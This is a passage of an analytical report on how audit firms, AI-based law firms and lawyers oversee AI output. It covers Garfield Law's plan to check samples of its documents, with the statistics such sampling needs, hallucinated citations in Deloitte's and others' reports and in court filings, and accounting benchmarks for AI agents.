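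The global rollout looks more gradual than Panson's date suggests. PwC Australia (2025) began moving clients to the firm's new audit platform in a global pilot, which covered five Australian clients, according to International Accounting Bulletin. In *AI-native audit*, PwC Australia promised the full version to every audit client by 2028. In November 2026, Andy Hammond, PwC's global assurance leader, told the Financial Times that PwC had run several parallel audits to test AI extensively without relying on it.

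These statements are consistent. PwC may have AI tools available in every phase of its US audits while separately testing more independent agents. Most audits of calendar year 2026 finish in early 2027, so it is too early to say whether Panson's hope came true. But a client who hears "end-to-end" could easily imagine something closer to KPMG's 100 agents than to a set of tools that auditors operate.

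PwC has been unusually open about how it measures the success of its AI tools. Jennifer Kosar, its US assurance AI leader, said that accuracy matters for a tool like Evidence Match, which gives a yes-or-no answer. For many other tools, PwC asks how helpful they were and whether they made the work faster, and Kosar said these measures could be as important as accuracy or more so.

This way of judging a tool makes sense for a research chatbot if the auditor reads the original rule anyway, but it would be a poor way to judge the planning tool. Suppose the tool updates all 12 of last year's risks in a few minutes but omits the client's new factory abroad, which nobody audited last year. The team would call it fast and helpful, and the omission might never be discovered. PwC could test for this by removing a known risk from a finished plan and seeing whether the tool and its users put it back.

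### Deloitte's more cautious position

Deloitte avoids predicting that people will leave parts of the audit. It told Maurer that agents enhance human auditors rather than replace them, and Will Bible, who leads its digital audit products, said quality ultimately depends on "human judgment, professional skepticism and accountability". Maurer called this a more conservative public stance, meant to reassure clients. The newspaper disclosed that Deloitte sponsors the section where the article appeared.

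In 2025 Deloitte's auditors used generative AI to draft accounting memos and to check figures in financial statements against supporting records. On 24 June 2026 Deloitte connected its new and existing agents in Omnia, its audit platform, which serves nearly 85,000 staff (Deloitte, 2026). The agents identify possible risks, extract data, analyse evidence, draft documentation and develop preliminary conclusions for auditors to review. They also help check whether a client has made the required disclosures.

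Deloitte's agents do much the same tasks as KPMG's. In its US announcement, Deloitte even said the agents could coordinate and execute "entire workflows", but it left out "entire" in the global version the same day. Deloitte is cautious mainly in what it promises. It has not named a year in which agents will take over a particular type of test, and it describes people as supervising and validating AI.

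A preliminary conclusion can still influence the auditor who reviews it. If an agent drafts a conclusion that a customer's unpaid debt is probably recoverable, the auditor may look for reasons to agree. The British and Dutch regulators like auditors to form their own view first, and Omnia could require this by hiding the draft until the auditor has written down their view.

National practices can also move at their own speed. Alkan reported that Deloitte's Dutch firm had rolled out an AI tool called Headstart across its practice, with the aim of supporting virtually all legally required audits. This is ambitious for a firm with a cautious reputation, but "supporting" again doesn't specify who does the work.

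### Why the firms keep people in charge

The firms' reasons for keeping people in charge overlap, but they would have different consequences if agents improved.

Paul Goodhew, who leads innovation in EY's assurance practice, told Alkan that auditors must decide whether information from AI is "accurate, relevant and appropriate". A firm can measure accuracy. If an agent extracted invoice amounts correctly 99.99 per cent of the time, a person would have little reason to check every amount. Relevance is harder to test because it depends on the client. For example, a payment to a small travel agency may seem trivial unless the auditor knows that the finance director's brother owns the agency.

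Christian Peo, KPMG's US head of audit, said "Auditor judgment cannot be automated." But in the UK, KPMG's agents drafted conclusions and asked questions that Burnet praised, and both tasks involve something that looks like judgement. Peo's claim is more convincing if he meant that an auditor must make the final judgement because an auditor has to answer for it. Bible gave the same reason in mentioning accountability, and it would still apply if agents made fewer mistakes than people.

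Kosar made a more practical argument for PwC. When reporters asked whether the tools would reduce the minimum number of staff on an audit, she replied that AI systems need experts to build, test and monitor them. This is true, but those experts are separate from the audit team, and hiring more of them cannot make up for a team that is too small to review its own file.

But the firms have a financial reason to reduce human review. Audit firms have traditionally charged for large teams of juniors. KPMG's UK firm acknowledged that AI clearly saves time but would not say whether its fees would fall. KPMG's international organisation has already cited AI to negotiate a lower fee from its own auditor. If clients do the same, firms will save money only by using agents to reduce the hours people work, including time spent on review. The firms don't discuss this conflict when they explain why people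 remain in charge.

### The evidence from outside the firms

EY's inspection results have improved, but this may not be independent evidence that AI works. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 28 per cent of the EY audits they examined in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025, according to *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026), an article for corporate lawyers. EY itself called the improvement the direct result of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI.

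The figures come from independent inspectors, but the explanation for the improvement comes from EY itself. The agents cannot have caused the improvement, because EY launched them in April 2026. The assistants EY introduced in 2025 probably contributed little either, since Jackson told Bloomberg Tax that their benefits would appear in future inspections. EY had also dropped some clients, standardised its audits, given difficult accounting questions to central teams and moved more than two thirds of the work to before the client's year end. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of deficiencies.

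A survey by the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a research group for large audit firms, found in October 2026 that 23 per cent of audit committee chairs had "limited" confidence in AI, the Financial Times reported. These chairs are the directors who oversee the auditor on the company's behalf. They worried about invented information, data security, and auditors relying on AI too much. The firms have to overcome these doubts to sell AI-based audits, but most directors have no way to test an agent's accuracy.

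The FRC could test it, or at least ask for the data. KPMG gave the FRC a high-level overview of Project Exponential, which is a sensible start but not an independent evaluation. An inspector would learn far more from a list of every disagreement between the agents and the auditors, showing which was right in each case.

### Conditions for the next stage

Each firm has disclosed something about how it controls the introduction of agents, but none of these disclosures includes a numerical threshold that an agent must meet before people do less.

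| Firm | What it has disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Testing and certification before release, monitoring for changes in a model's behaviour, agents across all audit activities by 2028 | Pilot results, pass marks, the amount of human review for each task |
| KPMG | Pilot, limited deployment and scaling up; all US private company audits in 2027 | Error rates, the comparison of parallel audits, what would delay a stage |
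| PwC | Accuracy as a measure for matching tools, usefulness and speed for many others | The accuracy achieved, the level required, results of its parallel audits |
| Deloitte | Human review of preliminary conclusions, governance and controls throughout a tool's life | Test results, any criteria for giving agents more authority |

The firms may have such numbers internally and have some good reasons not to publish them. A competitor could use them in its marketing, and a fraudster might learn which errors an agent tends to miss. But a firm could publish the form of its rule without revealing an agent's weak points. For example, it might say that an agent must complete 500 tests alongside auditors, that a separate team must investigate every disagreement, and that the agent returns to the pilot stage if it misses more material errors than the auditors did.

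Such a rule would also allow the deployment dates to change. In April 2026, before the summer pilot of its orchestration agents had begun, KPMG announced that it would fully deploy agents on certain tests in 2027. It may well postpone the deployment if the pilot went badly, but it has not said what result would lead it to postpone.

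## Garfield Law and the plan to check samples instead of every output

None of the Big Four has published the test an agent must pass before auditors check less of its work. In 2025 the founder of Garfield Law, a small English firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts, publicly described a plan to check every document at first and later only a sample. Garfield's work is simple enough that we can calculate what evidence such a change would need.

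The firm helps businesses claim up to £10,000 in the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a user uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the legal deadline for a claim has passed, looks for signs that the debtor is insolvent, and advises whether the user has a claim. It then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or, for £7.50, a letter before action, the formal demand sent before a court claim. If the debtor disputes the debt, the system prompts the user for more information and drafts a reply. It can also prepare the court claim and the documents for a trial.

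Garfield combines AI with an expert system, software that applies rules written by specialists. Court procedure determines most of the steps, so Garfield is probably closer to a fixed workflow than to an agent that decides for itself what to do next.

### What the regulator approved

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales. It licensed Garfield on 14 March 2025, according to its *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*, and announced the licence in May. The founder, commercial litigator Philip Young, told Legal Futures that he had agreed with the SRA to spend six months on a "stealth roll-out", but had to launch the firm publicly after journalists noticed it (*Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*).

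In its announcement, the SRA said that Garfield takes a step only if the client has approved it. The system cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it. Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must have a minimum level of insurance. The SRA also mentioned greater oversight of claims during the launch.

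The SRA's register lists only general conditions on Garfield's licence, and none about AI. Client approval and the bar on case law are features of the product that the SRA examined, while every law firm must have responsible solicitors and insurance. According to Legal IT Insider's *Garfield.Law*, the SRA regulates the human-led law firm, not the AI product. The UK's audit regulator takes the same approach to audit firms.

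The client's approval is a real but limited control. A plumber who reads a draft letter can see whether the amount is wrong or the customer has already paid. But he is unlikely to know whether the system has applied the right deadline, so a solicitor still has to check the law.

The SRA did not specify in its announcement how many documents a solicitor must read. "Greater oversight" at launch implies there may be less later, but the SRA did not say what would justify a reduction.

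### What happened to the plan

Young told Legal Futures that he was watching all the documents from live claims and would move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in them. In June 2025 he told Law360 that he expected to concentrate the sampling on higher-risk work (*AI-Powered Law Firm Sparks Debate On Legal Sector's Future*, 2025). He expected the technology eventually to check its own accuracy as a "first sift", with people looking only at the doubtful cases.

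Garfield's prices help explain the plan to check samples. In a television programme that compared Garfield with a trainee solicitor, the trainee's time cost £225 an hour before tax. At that rate, Garfield's charges of £7.50 and £2 would pay for two minutes and about half a minute of checking. The £100 it charged for the court documents in the programme would pay for almost 27 minutes. At these prices, a solicitor can therefore check a court claim properly but can hardly read thousands of reminders.

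Later in 2025 the High Court ruled in *Mazur* that unqualified staff cannot conduct litigation, even under a solicitor's supervision. Young responded that Garfield's software is not a person and so cannot conduct litigation in the legal sense. He added that a qualified solicitor "checks each document before it is sent", according to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*. That solicitor was Young himself, and he said he would hire more if there were too many documents for him to check. He still planned automated checks, but now described them as an addition to human oversight.

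This was more cautious than what he had told Law360. He had used the full check to defend the firm's legal position, so dropping it soon afterwards would have been awkward. In July 2026, *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) still described qualified lawyers as overseeing the output of firms like Garfield, which could mean checking every output or only a sample.

By June 2026 Garfield said it had processed more than 600 claims, worth between £30 and £10,000 each, and recovered about £500,000, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026). It had won its first trial that May. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* reports that the client, a freelancer, recovered £7,000 and defeated a counterclaim after paying Garfield about £400. A human barrister argued the case and called the AI-drafted documents "more than sufficient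 for the purposes of this trial".

Legal Cheek wrote that no lawyer had handled the work before the trial. This conflicts with Young's statement that a solicitor checks each document, unless Legal Cheek meant only that no lawyer drafted them. One win is weak evidence about the other 600 claims. The number of claims and the money recovered show that customers use the service and often get paid, but the case for sampling depends on how often Young had to correct a document.

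### How newer firms check their work

The SRA has since authorised other AI-based firms. LawFairy (2026), which announced its authorisation in February, uses generative AI only for its user interface. Lawyers write and validate legal rules in advance, and ordinary software applies them to questions such as whether someone meets a fixed eligibility test. The same facts always give the same answer, so LawFairy can do most of its checking before any client arrives. It would still need to check that the interface had interpreted the client's facts correctly.

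Conclusive Legal, a litigation firm that launched in November 2026, has a solicitor check everything, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). Rose (2026) reports in *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* that Kyra Law, a firm for startups that is not currently regulated, does the same. Both firms can afford this more easily than Garfield because they charge more. Conclusive charges at least £795 for a letter before action and a half-hour call, about 100 times Garfield's price for the letter alone. Kyra quoted £10,000 for the legal work on one client's fundraising.

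A firm that checks fewer outputs will also have to defend that choice if something goes wrong. In August 2026 the SRA issued a warning notice on the misuse of AI, and Mondaq's *SRA AI Warning Notice* advises that firms may have to explain what checks, training and supervision they had in place beforehand.

### How many clean documents are enough

Suppose Young reads n letters and finds no errors. Each letter has the same probability, p, of containing an error, and an error in one letter does not make an error in another more likely. The chance that a letter is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n.

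A run of clean letters is unlikely if the error rate is high. The 95 per cent upper limit is the error rate at which a completely clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

| Letters checked, all clean | Approximate limit (3/n) | Exact limit |
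|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

So finding no errors in 300 letters supports an error rate below about 1 per cent, but it does not prove that the rate is zero or show that it is probably close to 1 per cent.

By the same reasoning, one error in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent for 300 letters. Conclusive's founder told Legal Futures that the company's system had found all but one of 152 issues that testers planted in a document. If the issues were independent and typical, the system might still miss up to 3.1 per cent of such issues. But they were all in one document, and issues that somebody thought of planting may be easier to find than those in real cases.

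Garfield's 600 claims would be enough for a useful estimate if Young had recorded his corrections. He should count claims, not documents, because the documents in one claim are not independent. If the system misreads an invoice date, the same wrong date may appear in the reminder, the letter before action and the court claim.

### Where the calculation fails

If Garfield replaces its language model, a clean run of 300 letters from the old model would be little evidence about the new one. This is why the UK audit regulator lists a material update as a reason to certify a tool again. Garfield could run the new model on the 300 old cases and have a solicitor examine every difference, but this would not test new types of claim. In 2025 Young was planning to add loans and landlord-tenant debts, and a good record on plumbers' invoices would be little evidence of how well Garfield would handle those.

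The sample also has to resemble the later work. In mid-2025 about two fifths of Garfield's users were lawyers, according to Legal Futures, and most of the law firms were collecting their own debts. Lawyers probably supply clearer facts and better documents than most small businesses, so letters written for them may contain fewer errors. Kyra's co-founder told Rose that the accuracy of its AI "varies a lot by the type of work", which is a reason to measure accuracy separately for each type.

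Defended claims show how an overall figure can mislead. Young told Legal Futures that they take the most time to check but, according to official statistics, make up only about 2 to 5 per cent of cases. If that rate held for Garfield's 600 claims, 12 to 30 would have been defended. Even if none of those contained an error, the upper limit on their error rate would be about 22 per cent for 12 claims and 10 per cent for 30. A firm could therefore have excellent evidence about its letters but almost none about its most difficult work.

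So it would make sense for Young to keep reading every defended claim while sampling the letters, which fits his plan to concentrate on higher-risk work. But he would also need a random sample of the routine letters to estimate their error rate. The same applies to the "first sift". If the software refers 50 of 1,000 letters to him, he should also read some of the 950 it passed.

The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every error. If Young catches only half of them, the chance that he finds an error in a given letter is p/2, and the limit doubles to 6/n. He would then need to check 600 letters without finding an error to support a rate below 1 per cent. He could estimate the share he catches by having a colleague plant errors. Young also built the product, so a solicitor who didn't build it might be a better judge of it.

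Some errors are hard to classify. In the television programme, Garfield and the trainee each prepared a claim for a builder who was owed £4,500. Garfield took less than ten minutes and the trainee four hours. Without knowing who had written which, the trainee's supervisor preferred the trainee's documents because they contained more information. She called Garfield's "a good attempt" but thought the judge would have to ask "quite a few questions". A checker who looked only for false statements might have passed Garfield's documents, so a firm has to decide whether an omission is an error before it starts counting errors.

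A solicitor who checked only outgoing letters would miss other errors. The usual deadline for a claim under a simple contract is six years, but a deed, a more formal kind of contract, allows 12. If the system mistook a deed for a simple contract, it might advise a client with an eight-year-old debt to give up, and no letter would go out for the solicitor to check. Young would also need to sample the cases the system rejected.

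This mistake could cost the client £10,000, while a misspelt street name might cost nothing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases each contain an error that costs £50 to correct. A firm might reasonably accept the total of £500. If one of those errors instead loses a £10,000 claim, the total rises to £10,450. A firm should therefore set a separate limit for serious errors, and may need to check everything that could cause one.

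Finally, sampling takes time to reveal a new fault. Suppose Garfield sends 100 letters a week, a solicitor checks ten of them at random, and an update raises the error rate to 5 per cent. The solicitor would have a 40 per cent chance of finding an error in any one week, and on average would find the first one after two and a half weeks. By then the firm would have produced about 12 faulty letters. After any update, the firm should go back to checking everything for a while.

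### Debt claims and audits

Checking a debt claim is a lot like vouching expenses. In both tasks, software reads an invoice, extracts an amount and a date, and applies fairly clear rules. An audit firm could use the same calculation to decide how many of an agent's matches to check, and it could collect the evidence much faster. A firm the size of EY could easily check thousands of matches from each type of client.

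But errors in debt claims are much more likely to be noticed than errors in audits. The client reads the letter, and a debtor who does not owe the money has good reason to say so. If the case reaches court, a judge examines it too. These people catch some of the errors that a solicitor's sample misses, and the firm can learn from their complaints. In an audit, a client whose accounts look better than they should may be glad that the auditor missed something, and the investors who would object never see the working papers.

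Errors also have different consequences in an audit than in Garfield's work. If Garfield gets 1 per cent of 600 claims wrong, six clients have a faulty claim, each worth no more than £10,000. The other 594 claims are unaffected. An auditor combines thousands of checks into one opinion, so a few errors in large entries can make the whole opinion wrong.

Debt claims differ most from the parts of an audit that require an estimate. A solicitor can tell whether a letter is right by checking it against the invoice and the court rules. When an agent estimates how much a bank will lose on its loans, the auditor may not know for years whether the estimate was good, and reasonable experts may disagree in the meantime. People would have to agree on what makes an estimate clean before they could count 300 clean ones. Garfield's plan is therefore a reasonable model for matching invoices, but an audit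 firm that adopted it would still need people to examine each important estimate.

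## AI errors that passed human review in consulting and law

Garfield's letters follow a few standard forms. Consultants and lawyers also use AI for longer documents that cite books, articles and court judgments. Since 2025, many of these documents have reached clients and judges with hallucinated references, which cite works that do not exist. These errors are useful evidence about human review because anybody can look up a reference, and clients and courts have asked why nobody did so earlier.

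### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia can suspend the welfare payments of jobseekers who miss appointments or break other conditions. Software applies many of these rules, known as the Targeted Compliance Framework. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to examine whether the system worked as intended. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, for about A$440,000.

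According to correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), on 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors in Deloitte's report. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. An article it cited by Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. It cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title, and used this work on welfare conditions to support a point about software design. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, said he had alerted the media. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

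Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own assistant, MyAssist, for two "publishing related tasks". Staff asked the AI to shorten a summary of a court case, *Amato*, and to complete their source list and draft citations according to a style guide.

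The instruction to "complete" the citations may have caused the errors. A language model given an author and part of a title can supply a plausible publisher and year in the correct style. Crawford had published blog posts with similar titles, so the AI may have turned those posts into citations for books that do not exist.

Deloitte said its training tells staff to review all AI output against source materials. Staff reviewed this output before using it and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte did not explain how they reviewed it. A reviewer who thought of the task as formatting might have checked the commas and italics, which can be correct even when the cited book does not exist. Looking up each source would have exposed the false references. Even comparing the list before and after the formatting would have shown which details the AI had added.

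Deloitte said in its letter that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, disputed this on 8 September. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI as the cause. Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She asked the firm to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the fee. Fortune reported in October that Deloitte had agreed to a partial refund.

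The department published a corrected report on 3 October, after a review directed by Deloitte's chief risk officer. The new version disclosed an AI tool based on GPT-4o, according to an Australian Financial Review article copied by RealKM (2025). The department had approved this tool for analysing code. Deloitte did not disclose the two publishing tasks in its list of changes, so a reader could easily blame the wrong use of AI. The report needed further corrections in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

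Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. This is plausible for its analysis of the code, which did not depend on the books attributed to Crawford. But the department had paid for independent assurance, and a reader who finds that the report cites books that don't exist has less reason to trust the parts that only Deloitte could check.

### Reports from the other large audit firms

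In November 2025, invented research was found in a Deloitte report for a Canadian government client, as Fortune reported. KPMG, EY and PwC had similar problems in 2026. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined references in all three firms' publications. It has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a source exists.

GPTZero found that only 5 of 45 citations in a KPMG report on agentic AI were accurate, according to the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), a summary the OECD labels as AI-generated. KPMG withdrew the report after the bank UBS, the UK's National Health Service and Swiss Federal Railways disputed claims about their use of AI, according to People Matters' *KPMG withdraws AI report after UBS, NHS and Swiss Railways dispute claims*.

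ACCA's AB magazine reported that EY Canada withdrew a report in which, by one count, up to 60 per cent of the references were hallucinated. According to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*, the report gave the same $200 billion figure for the value of the world's loyalty programmes and for unclaimed loyalty points. A careful reader could have questioned the matching figures without checking any sources.

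Umesh (2026), in *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors*, writes that errors appeared in PwC's reports on AI and electric vehicles. According to ThePrint, PwC said it expects employees to follow its quality controls.

None of these documents was an audit, and public scandals are a poor guide to how often AI errors get into audits. Firms probably review audit files more strictly than marketing reports. But the public never sees an audit's working papers, so outsiders can't find errors in them the way they can find a false footnote in a published report.

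### What English lawyers must check

The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with two cases of invented law. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them in their work. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would when relying on a trainee's work.

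Frederick Ayinde challenged a London council for not housing him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted his claim. She cited five cases that did not exist and wrote that the council had to provide accommodation, although the wording of the law was only that it "may". One invented case had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates.

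The solicitors who had hired Forey, at the charity Haringey Law Centre, trusted her as a specialist although she was still learning the job. They did not check barristers' citations, and it had not occurred to Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor in charge, that a barrister would cite imaginary cases. Forey said nobody had checked her written work during the second half of her training, though her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision.

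The lawyers had another chance to catch the error when the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the five cases. Amadigwe and a paralegal asked Forey for copies, but she never supplied them. Instead she drafted a reply that called the problem "cosmetic errors", and asked one of them to review it. Amadigwe changed "me" and "I" to "we" and told the paralegal to send it, without finding out whether the cases existed.

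A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The High Court then referred Forey and Amadigwe to their regulators. It found sufficient grounds to start contempt proceedings against Forey but decided not to, partly because she was very junior and her supervisors might also have been at fault. Forey denied knowingly using AI. The court thought either she had included the fake cases deliberately or her denial was untrue, so it did not establish that AI had produced them.

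In the second case, the client admitted using AI. Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from a bank and had done his own legal research, which his solicitor, Abid Hussain, submitted to the court without checking it. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the real cases did not support the argument. One fake judgment was attributed to the judge hearing the case. A barrister had seen the documents and advised against the application, but had not pointed out the fake citations. The court referred Hussain and his firm to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

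English lawyers had received official warnings about invented cases since 2023. The court concluded that guidance alone was "insufficient" and said it would ask in future whether the heads of firms and chambers had taken practical measures.

### The American rule and a lost lawsuit

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains US lawyers' duties when using generative AI (GAI). The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states base their own rules on. It says managers must set clear policies on generative AI, and that the amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by the legal-data company Vaquill (2026).

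The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts. If the lawyer has tested the tool on some of them and found the summaries accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read the rest. This is close to Garfield's plan to check samples. Before filing material with a court, however, a lawyer must review the AI's output, including the citations, and correct any errors. The stricter rule makes sense because a brief usually contains few enough citations for a person to check them all, and a single false one can mislead a judge.

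In a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases the defence lawyer cited in one brief did not exist, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). When the court demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and so did his next proposed brief. He had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself.

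A language model that judges a citation by whether it looks plausible may accept a fake for the same reason that another model produced it, so a single search of a court database is a better check than three such reviews.

In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case because of the lawyer's mistake. In October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, a less serious consequence than the client's.

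### When large firms' reviews failed

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm, apologised in April 2026 for false citations in an emergency motion. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the opposing lawyers found them. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm had policies and compulsory training on AI, but told the judge that staff had not followed its protocols. A secondary review also failed to catch the false citations, according to Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (2026). The second reviewer may have assumed that somebody had already checked the sources.

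In the English case *Cork v Smith* (2026), a junior lawyer at an international firm sent the court an invented version of an insolvency rule. Mondaq's *Who Bears The Risk?* reports that a partner and a senior associate admitted inadequate supervision but said they had not known the junior was using AI. The judge discovered the mistake by comparing the quotation with the legislation, a check that someone should make however the junior found the rule.

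Sometimes the reviewer has too little time. In a Delaware case reported in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026), a local lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two. This was lenient towards someone who had been open about his mistake, but his name on the brief did not mean he had checked it.

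### Counting the cases

The best-known count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database had 712 cases in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill.

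Many of these cases are not evidence about professional review, because 885 of the 1,492 American entries involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill counted 587 cases involving lawyers: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025, 361 from 2026 up to October, and apparently one without a date. Only 116 of them record a professional sanction, since the database also includes warnings and orders to explain. Vaquill sells legal data to people who want to avoid such mistakes, but its figures come from a public download that others can check.

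The increase may mean that lawyers use AI more, that judges and opponents have learned to look for fake citations, or that Charlotin hears about more cases. He does not claim to cover every fake citation, and he cannot include those that nobody noticed.

The count also cannot give a failure rate for human review, because nobody reports the errors that lawyers catch before filing. For example, the two hypothetical professions below would look identical in Charlotin's database.

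| | Careful profession | Careless profession |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with invented citations | 1,000 | 50 |
| Drafts corrected before filing | 950 | 0 |
| Drafts filed with invented citations | 50 | 50 |
| Filings that a court exposes | 40 | 40 |

Review stops 95 per cent of the bad drafts in the first profession and none in the second, but only a test with planted errors could show this difference.

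Some indirect evidence suggests that much false output never reaches a court decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which research tools made for lawyers hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. If errors are nearly that common in ordinary use, the few hundred cases exposed each year must be a small fraction of the total. Lawyers may have caught the other errors, or nobody may have noticed them.

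### A sound rule or a weak safeguard?

These incidents can be read as people breaking a sound rule. Forey, Hussain and the New York lawyer did not look up what they cited. The council's solicitor searched for the five cases and found that they did not exist. Checking whether a case exists is quick and gives a clear answer, so the rule catches invented cases when somebody follows it.

Deloitte's report fits this reading less well, because the firm's staff did review the AI's output. If they had compared every reference with its source, as their training required, they would almost certainly have found the nonexistent books. They probably did an easier check that the firm could still call a review.

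The other reading is that a rule people break so often is a weak safeguard. Suppose looking up every reference catches 99 per cent of fakes, but lawyers do it for only 80 per cent of documents. If fakes are equally common in checked and unchecked documents, the rule catches about 79 per cent of them. Making the lookup perfect would raise this only to 80 per cent, while getting lawyers to do it for 95 per cent of documents would raise it to 94 per cent. The real figure could be lower, because a lawyer who lets a chatbot do all the research may be more likely to skip the check.

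More training may not help much. Deloitte and Sullivan & Cromwell already had training, and completing a course does not prove that someone learned the material. KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to answer a question in a training course about AI, and caught 28 people using AI to cheat in internal tests that financial year, according to Business Standard's *KPMG partner fined A$10,000 for using AI tools to cheat in test* (2026).

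The published cases don't show how weak the safeguard is, because the number of successful checks is unknown. But they support the second reading in one important respect, because firms with policies, training and several layers of review still released documents in which nobody had looked up all the sources. A firm therefore needs a way to ensure that the check happens. Florida has tried to do this by requiring court filings to include a statement verifying that the cited authorities exist. The statement may remind a forgetful lawyer to check, but a lawyer who signs briefs without reading the cases can also sign the statement without checking.

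Staff would find it harder to evade a system that blocked a document's release until they had attached a copy of every source. Forey could not produce copies of her five cases, which should have ended the matter weeks before the hearing. The copies would have to come directly from a trusted database, because a lawyer can submit fabricated ones. In *Mata v Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, the court asked a lawyer for the judgments he had cited, and he submitted extracts that ChatGPT had invented.

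If copies were attached, reviewers would no longer have to find out whether each source existed, and could spend their time checking whether it said what the author claimed. A person would still have to read the sources to catch real ones that don't support the text, such as Carney's article or many of Al-Haroun's cases.

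## How reliable AI agents are at accounting work

A wrong entry in a company's ledger can look exactly like a right one, which makes it harder to spot than a false reference in a published report, which a reader can look up. The largest audit firms have not published their agents' error rates, so most public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. These mostly test bookkeeping, which is the client's side of the work. The results are still relevant to auditing, because an agent that can't reconcile accounts probably can't be relied on to check someone else's reconciliation.

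In 2025 the research team Penrose Labs created AccountingBench to test whether language models could close the books of a real business, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. Closing the books means checking and completing a company's records at the end of a period. The models closed the books month by month, and their errors built up because each month starts from the previous month's balances. For example, if an agent records a £3,000 payment twice in January, the books show £3,000 too little cash at the start of February. The agent then has to find the old mistake or explain away the difference.

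### A month-end test of newer models

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) reports how nine newer models did on 160 bookkeeping tasks. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, built the benchmark with the finance software company Ramp. The tasks are set in ten invented companies at the end of a month, and include reconciling two sets of records, entering transactions, explaining departures from a budget, and working out accruals.

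The agent receives a short request and has to find the relevant files itself, between seven and eight on average. Accountants wrote about 14 yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether the answer gives the right total for a group of bills. Another language model then marks the agent's final answer. Its marks agreed with the majority view of three experts 97 per cent of the time.

Each model attempted every task eight times. The table gives the results for the four best models.

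| Model | Average share of criteria met | Tasks fully right on one attempt | Fully right at least once in eight | Fully right all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
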